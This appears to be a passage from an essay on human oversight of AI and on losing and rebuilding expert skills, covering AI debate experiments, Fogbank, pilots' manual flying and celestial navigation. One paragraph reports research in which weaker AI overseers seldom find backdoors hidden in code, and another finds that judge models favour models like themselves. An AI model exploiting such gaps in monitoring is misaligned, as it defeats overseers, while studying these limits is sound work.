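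In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which is right. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones. If one system argues that a contract is sound and the other points to a missing clause, the first has to show where the contract covers the problem. The person judging then needs to understand only that dispute, not the whole contract.

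Debate between AI systems has helped non-experts in some experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answering questions about stories they could not read were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that people judged disputed COVID-19 claims about 10 per cent more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue than after consulting one.

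In the experiment with stories, the judges lacked information rather than skill, and a quotation could settle the question. But someone who has never drafted a contract may be unable to tell which side is right even with every relevant passage in front of them.

Oversight also becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had AI models of different strengths play games in which one oversaw the other. They estimated that an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only 10 per cent when looking for a backdoor hidden in code. In chess, a player 400 points weaker would expect to win about one game in eleven. The overseers were models, so the results may not apply to people.

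Using one model to check another works less well if both make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar models' errors were, beyond the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the study controlled for accuracy.

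Suppose 20 of a thousand AI-drafted contracts contain a serious gap, and an AI checker misses a tenth of them at random, so two get through. If five of the gaps are instead of a kind that both the drafting model and the checker always overlook, the checker misses those five and one or two of the others. A second similar checker would probably catch the one or two but still miss the five. A lawyer who could spot two of those five would help more than the second checker, even if the lawyer was less accurate overall. That advantage shrinks if the lawyer learned the trade from the same models.

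Developers can choose checkers that differ from the model they check, or combine AI review with formal proof. But AI reviewers cannot yet reliably confirm that a specification is right. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in specifications that other models had written.

### When an expert's veto does harm

A human check can also make results worse. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per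 cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

If the rates for the very hard cases applied to the same 100 patients, the AI would be wrong in 17 cases. A doctor who replaced the AI's diagnosis whenever the two disagreed could therefore correct at most 17 mistakes. If the doctor corrected all 17, they would be right in only 19 of the other 83 cases and would replace 64 correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

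Keeping doctors in practice would not be enough to close a gap this large, because the physicians in the study found the cases too hard and had not lost their skill to this system. If the results were similar with real patients, it would be hard to justify requiring hospitals to let a generalist overrule the AI at will.

The study is weaker evidence about hospitals as they are now. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) notes that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle such cases, and neither took part in the comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. A simulation also starts with a case that someone has already written up, whereas on a ward someone may first have to notice that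 a patient is confused about which pills they have been taking.

A doctor can still improve on a more accurate AI by overruling it rarely. Suppose the doctor does so in five of the 100 cases, each time because of a fact the AI didn't have. If the doctor is right in four of those cases and the AI would have been right in only one, accuracy rises from 83 to 86 per cent. But knowing when to object is hard. Berger and colleagues found that people often keep a wrong answer when the AI has the right one.

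### Aims, local facts and real outcomes

Even if AI makes better diagnoses, people still have to decide what treatment is for. A patient might prefer three good months at home to six in hospital, and needs no medical training to say so. But someone has to turn this preference into instructions for the AI and recognise when a treatment plan doesn't fit it. The algebra example shows that a small change in translation can go unnoticed.

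People can also supply facts that the AI lacks. For example, a lawyer may have heard at lunch that a competitor is about to bid for the supplier. If the AI asks about such things, as MAI-DxO does when it questions a simulated patient, the lawyer no longer has to see why the news matters.

People who can't follow an AI's reasoning can still judge it by its results. A hospital can record whether patients recover, and a law firm can record which contracts end in disputes. Unlike a second model's opinion, an outcome doesn't depend on what any model has learned. This may be the best way for people to oversee work that is beyond them, but it needs many cases. If a firm follows 300 contracts to the end and none fails, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. By then the firm may have switched to a new model with different faults.

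Outcomes can also require expert interpretation. If an AI misses a rare disease and the patient dies, the hospital may record a more common cause of death unless a pathologist knows what to look for.

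## Can expertise be kept in reserve, or rebuilt once it is lost?

The time an organisation needs to recover a lost skill matters if machine checks and recorded outcomes leave gaps that only a skilled person can fill. The best-documented cases come from nuclear weapons work, because governments stopped some of it and later had to restart it.

### Could people forget how to build a nuclear bomb?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". The physics would survive in textbooks, but designers also rely on judgement they gain by building and testing weapons, and this could die out if nobody built or tested any for about two generations. Anyone who then wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the original drawings. The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews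 with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories.

The early history supports them. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because practical tasks such as shaping uranium were far harder than the physicists had expected. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. They spent part of that time producing plutonium in a country the war had devastated, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*.

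They also saw limits to the argument. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which the first ones did not. They could borrow skills from nuclear power and from other work with explosives, and might find a simpler way to build a crude weapon. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats tacit knowledge as only one of the things to dismantle in a weapons programme, alongside its materials and institutions. The same limits would apply to a profession that lost a skill to AI, since its members would know that people once had the skill and could learn from related trades.

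A closer parallel to the problem of oversight began in 1958, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years and designers relied more on computer models. Some senior staff left, and one interviewee recalled that people began to "lose touch with reality" and believe the models completely. After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the models had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. The designers had kept working throughout, but they became more confident without tests that could prove them wrong.

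### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and closed the production plant in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life, which required more Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the NNSA had kept few records of how to make the material, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left.

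NNSA expected to need two years of trial runs in a new plant, starting in March 2005, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, about 2 per cent of the programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

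The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, according to which staff reconstructed the process from historical records. They had not known that the warhead needed an impurity in the original Fogbank. Their version was purer, so they had to change the process to put the impurity back.

If the workers of the 1980s never knew that the impurity mattered, they could not have warned anyone. A plant that had kept running might have preserved the right recipe anyway, just as the old German forests maintained their soil without any forester understanding how. Interviewing experts before they retire would not capture this kind of knowledge.

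NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In its reply, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency admitted only that retirements had complicated the restart, and described the new material as at least as good as the old. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico was also sceptical of the alarm. Its *Curating the Stockpile* notes that officials had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, when production had needed only some emphasis.

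Management problems caused much of the delay. GAO pointed out that the plant's late opening matched the programme's one-year delay almost exactly. But NNSA also overestimated what it could still do. In 2000 it had considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

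A well-funded agency rebuilt a lost skill in about eight years, at a modest cost for a weapons programme. It had some records, a small pilot plant and, most importantly, a way to tell whether each batch was good. A law firm trying to rebuild a feel for contracts would find that kind of check the hardest to replace, because a draft with a gap in it can look finished.

### How regulators came to want pilots to fly by hand

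Airlines have tried for decades to preserve pilots' ability to fly by hand, even though automation has taken over much of that work. In 1996 a team at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of what the aircraft was doing. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned airlines of a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that the agency issued another alert in 2017, urging airlines to adopt policies that encourage manual flying. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) added that every pilot should be fully capable of flying by hand, and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise on ordinary flights.

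None of this advice is binding, and practice varies widely among European airlines. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes some airlines that require full automation except at take-off and landing, and others that encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA also recommends that pilots practise manual flying, but it is more cautious than the FAA about doing so on commercial flights, where practising with passengers on board carries its own risk.

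The evidence that practice works is reasonable but indirect. Among the airline pilots in *Flying the Needles*, recent flying predicted precise manual control better than total experience or time since flight school. A long career evidently doesn't preserve this skill permanently. But the study compared pilots who flew different amounts for other reasons and did not test a policy. European airlines' rules differ so much that researchers could compare their pilots' unaided flying, or how often their aircraft stray from the intended path.

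Regulators may also be encouraging the wrong practice. In the Boeing 747 simulator, pilots' reasoning had suffered more than their control of the aircraft, and FAA material on manual flying cites that finding. A pilot who switches off the autopilot on a quiet approach, while the computer still handles the navigation, is practising control of the aircraft, the skill that fades less. A simulator session with no map display and a faulty instrument would exercise the pilot's reasoning.

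### Steering by the stars

The US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have made it unnecessary. It began teaching the skill again in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system.

A navigator can find a ship's position by measuring the angle between a star and the horizon with a sextant, noting the exact time, and using printed tables to work out a line on the chart along which the ship must lie. A second star gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. This method is much less precise than GPS, but it doesn't depend on satellite signals, so a navigator can use it to detect GPS errors as well as to replace GPS.

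Most of celestial navigation is in books, which made it fairly easy to revive. The tacit part is mainly taking a good sight from a moving deck, and a student can check the result against GPS. A navigator who has learned to do this may still need regular practice to do it well under pressure. Reviving the judgement of a doctor or lawyer would take longer, because much less of it is written down.

### What organisations are trying with AI

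Few schemes for maintaining skill alongside AI have measured results, and those results seldom show whether people still have the skill years later.

**Sessions without AI** have the most relevant evidence behind them, although neither study was designed to test them. The Japanese and Polish doctors both did some colonoscopies without AI, but unaided detection fell only in Poland, so regular unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. Neither study varied the amount of unaided work, so we don't know from them how many AI-free days doctors need.

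**Asking for the user's judgement first** improved average accuracy in the analysis by Berger and colleagues. That is a good reason to design tools this way, but the analysis did not track anyone's skill over time. In education, the tutor tested in Turkey that gave hints avoided harm but did not improve learning.

The leading student programming contests already **test people without AI**. Contestants seem to use AI when they train without falling behind, but the contests may have attracted students who already had good habits.

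Simulators let people practice handling failures too rare to come up in ordinary work. The evidence from the surgical robot console class was only one trainee's impression. A legal version could give lawyers old contracts that later ended in court and ask them to find the weakness before telling them what went wrong. They would get feedback in an afternoon that normally takes years, though only on weaknesses that somebody eventually discovered.

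Other ideas remain proposals. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, Jacob Sherson and Janet Rafner of Aarhus University suggest that organisations track human capacity alongside productivity and profit, much as they track carbon emissions. Their measures include employees' confidence in their ability to use AI. Confidence would be a poor guide to deskilling, because a lawyer can become more confident with AI while getting worse at working without it. Organisations could measure the skill itself by planting errors in drafts for staff to find, or by testing staff each year without AI.

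Sherson expects deskilling to be "visible only in hindsight", which will be true for employers who never test their staff. A hospital that tests its doctors on a comparable set of recordings each year could detect a decline within a few years, but it has to start while they still have the skill so that it has a baseline for later scores.

In the same article, the information scientist Kevin Crowston proposes that society treat certain skills as "non-negotiable", such as verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. These skills are worth having but too general to protect most expert oversight, since a lawyer could have all three and still not notice that a clause is missing.

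Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that armed forces should train the practical judgement of people who use AI, which they think can't be codified or expressed in numbers. An army that accepted this would still need to know whether its training worked. It could run exercises in which the AI recommends the wrong target and record which officers object, even if nobody could write down how the best officers knew the target was wrong.

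### Who pays for practice?

Suppose a firm's 50 lawyers each spend four hours a month drafting without AI, and each hour costs the firm $100 in lost work. The firm pays $240,000 a year. Suppose also that this practice prevents an average of $360,000 in losses a year, half of which would have fallen on clients. The practice is worth its cost overall, yet the firm saves only $180,000 and would be $60,000 better off without it.

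The firm's share could be smaller still, because lawyers may take their skill to a rival and clients can't easily tell which firm has kept it.

NNSA pays the whole cost of maintaining warhead expertise and gets the whole benefit. Part of the $24 million it spent on its assembly plant while waiting for refurbished warheads went on maintaining technicians' skills, which a private firm would find hard to justify. But NNSA had stopped using its Fogbank pilot plant in 2003, when it moved the money to more urgent programmes. It restored some funding in 2004 but did less of the work than it had planned. So even an organisation that would gain from upkeep may put it off, because the harm from skipping one year is too small to notice.

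A professional regulator could solve part of the problem by requiring the same practice at every firm, so that no firm loses clients because it alone pays for it. The regulator could require a set number of hours, which is simple, but lawyers could waste them. If it required lawyers to pass an unaided test instead, each firm could find the cheapest way to prepare them, but they might learn little beyond what the test covers. A government could instead subsidise practice when much of the benefit goes to the public, for example when it keeps hospital doctors able to work through a computer failure.

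Firms could also jointly pay a small group of specialists to maintain a skill for all of them. This suits obvious failures that leave time to call for help, such as an outage in accounting software. But a reviewer who doesn't notice that a clause is missing from a draft won't call the specialists, so the people who read drafts still need enough skill to suspect a problem.

### Which skills are worth the cost?

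No profession can keep every skill that a machine takes over, and few people would want to go back to lighting fires with flint. Whether a skill merits upkeep depends on how often the tool is likely to fail, how much harm follows, whether someone could catch the error another way, and how long people would take to relearn the skill. A rough estimate of what its loss would cost each year is

f × u × h × m

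- **f** is the number of failures a year that call for the skill.
- **u** is the share of those failures that no other check would catch.
- **h** is the harm for each month that a failure continues.
- **m** is the number of months it continues, which includes the time before anyone notices as well as the time spent relearning.

One example is the ability to notice what is missing from an unusual contract. Suppose that once in ten years a new version of the firm's model starts leaving things out, that other checks catch this half of the time, and that the harm is $200,000 a month when they don't. If a dispute reveals the problem after 12 months and the lawyers need another 24 to regain their judgement, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.5 × $200,000 × 36, or $360,000 a year. This matches the figure in the earlier example and exceeds the $240,000 cost of practice.

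These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If better machine checking caught two thirds of such failures instead of half, the expected cost would fall to $240,000 and the practice would only break even. The hardest number to estimate is f, because a firm whose lawyers have stopped noticing gaps will think its model hardly ever leaves any. Where harm occurs within minutes, as in a cockpit, nobody has time to relearn a skill, so people must have it ready before the failure.

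A company can let its programmers forget the exact commands of a programming library such as Trio. An AI assistant might get these wrong five times a year in a way that matters, but in 95 per cent of cases the program would fail at once or a programmer would find the answer in the documentation. If each remaining error costs $4,000 a month until a programmer relearns the commands, and relearning takes a week, the expected cost is about $250 a year. One hour of practice a month for 50 programmers, at $100 an hour, would cost $60,000 a year. The company can use those hours for practice at finding faults in code that runs without error messages.
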